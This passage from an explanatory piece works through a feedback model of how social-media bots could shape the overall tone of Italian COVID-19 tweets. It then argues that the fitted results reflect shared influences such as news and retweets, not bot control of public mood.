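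Let q be the bots' share of tweets, B the share of bots' tweets that are positive, and p the share of people's tweets that would be positive without any bots. Assume that bots ignore everyone else and that people follow the first equation above. In the long run, recent tone settles at the overall positive share M, so

M = q × B + (1 − q) × [(1 − g) × p + g × M].

Solving for M gives

M = w × B + (1 − w) × p, where w = q / (1 − (1 − q) × g).

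The number w is the bots' long-run weight in the overall tone. Flagged accounts sent about 2.4% of the Italian COVID-19 tweets with a clear tone. The table shows what w would be for these accounts at different strengths of feedback. The feedback strengths are illustrative, not estimated.

| Feedback weight g | Bots' long-run weight w |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 71% |
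| 1 | 100% |

With g at 0.9, bots would count for about eight times their share of tweets. The effect on the COVID-19 data would still be modest, because the flagged accounts' tone was close to everyone else's. They would have raised the overall positive share by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.08 from their own messages alone. If all their tweets had been negative and the positive share among people had started at 50%, the overall positive share would have fallen to about 40%.

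At g = 1, people have no baseline of their own and only repeat what they have recently seen, so any group of bots that never changes its tone, however small, eventually determines everyone else's tone.

That result shows why the fitted model can't be read this way. For the ten days of general Italian traffic, the fitted value of g approached 1. Taken causally, this would mean that flagged accounts, which posted about 3% of the tweets, were close to determining the mood of Italian-language Twitter on every subject. A more believable explanation is that news, time of day and popular topics make neighbouring tweets alike. Retweets would have the same effect if the team kept them in the data, since 500 people sharing a cheerful message within an hour would produce a long run of positive tweets even if nobody's mood changed.

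When Aletti's team fitted the model only to tweets from accounts flagged as bots, recent tone improved the predictions by nearly as much as it did for all accounts. Software that posts headlines doesn't change its tone in response to other software. If most of these accounts were bots, something else was changing their tone, and it could have been changing people's tone too.
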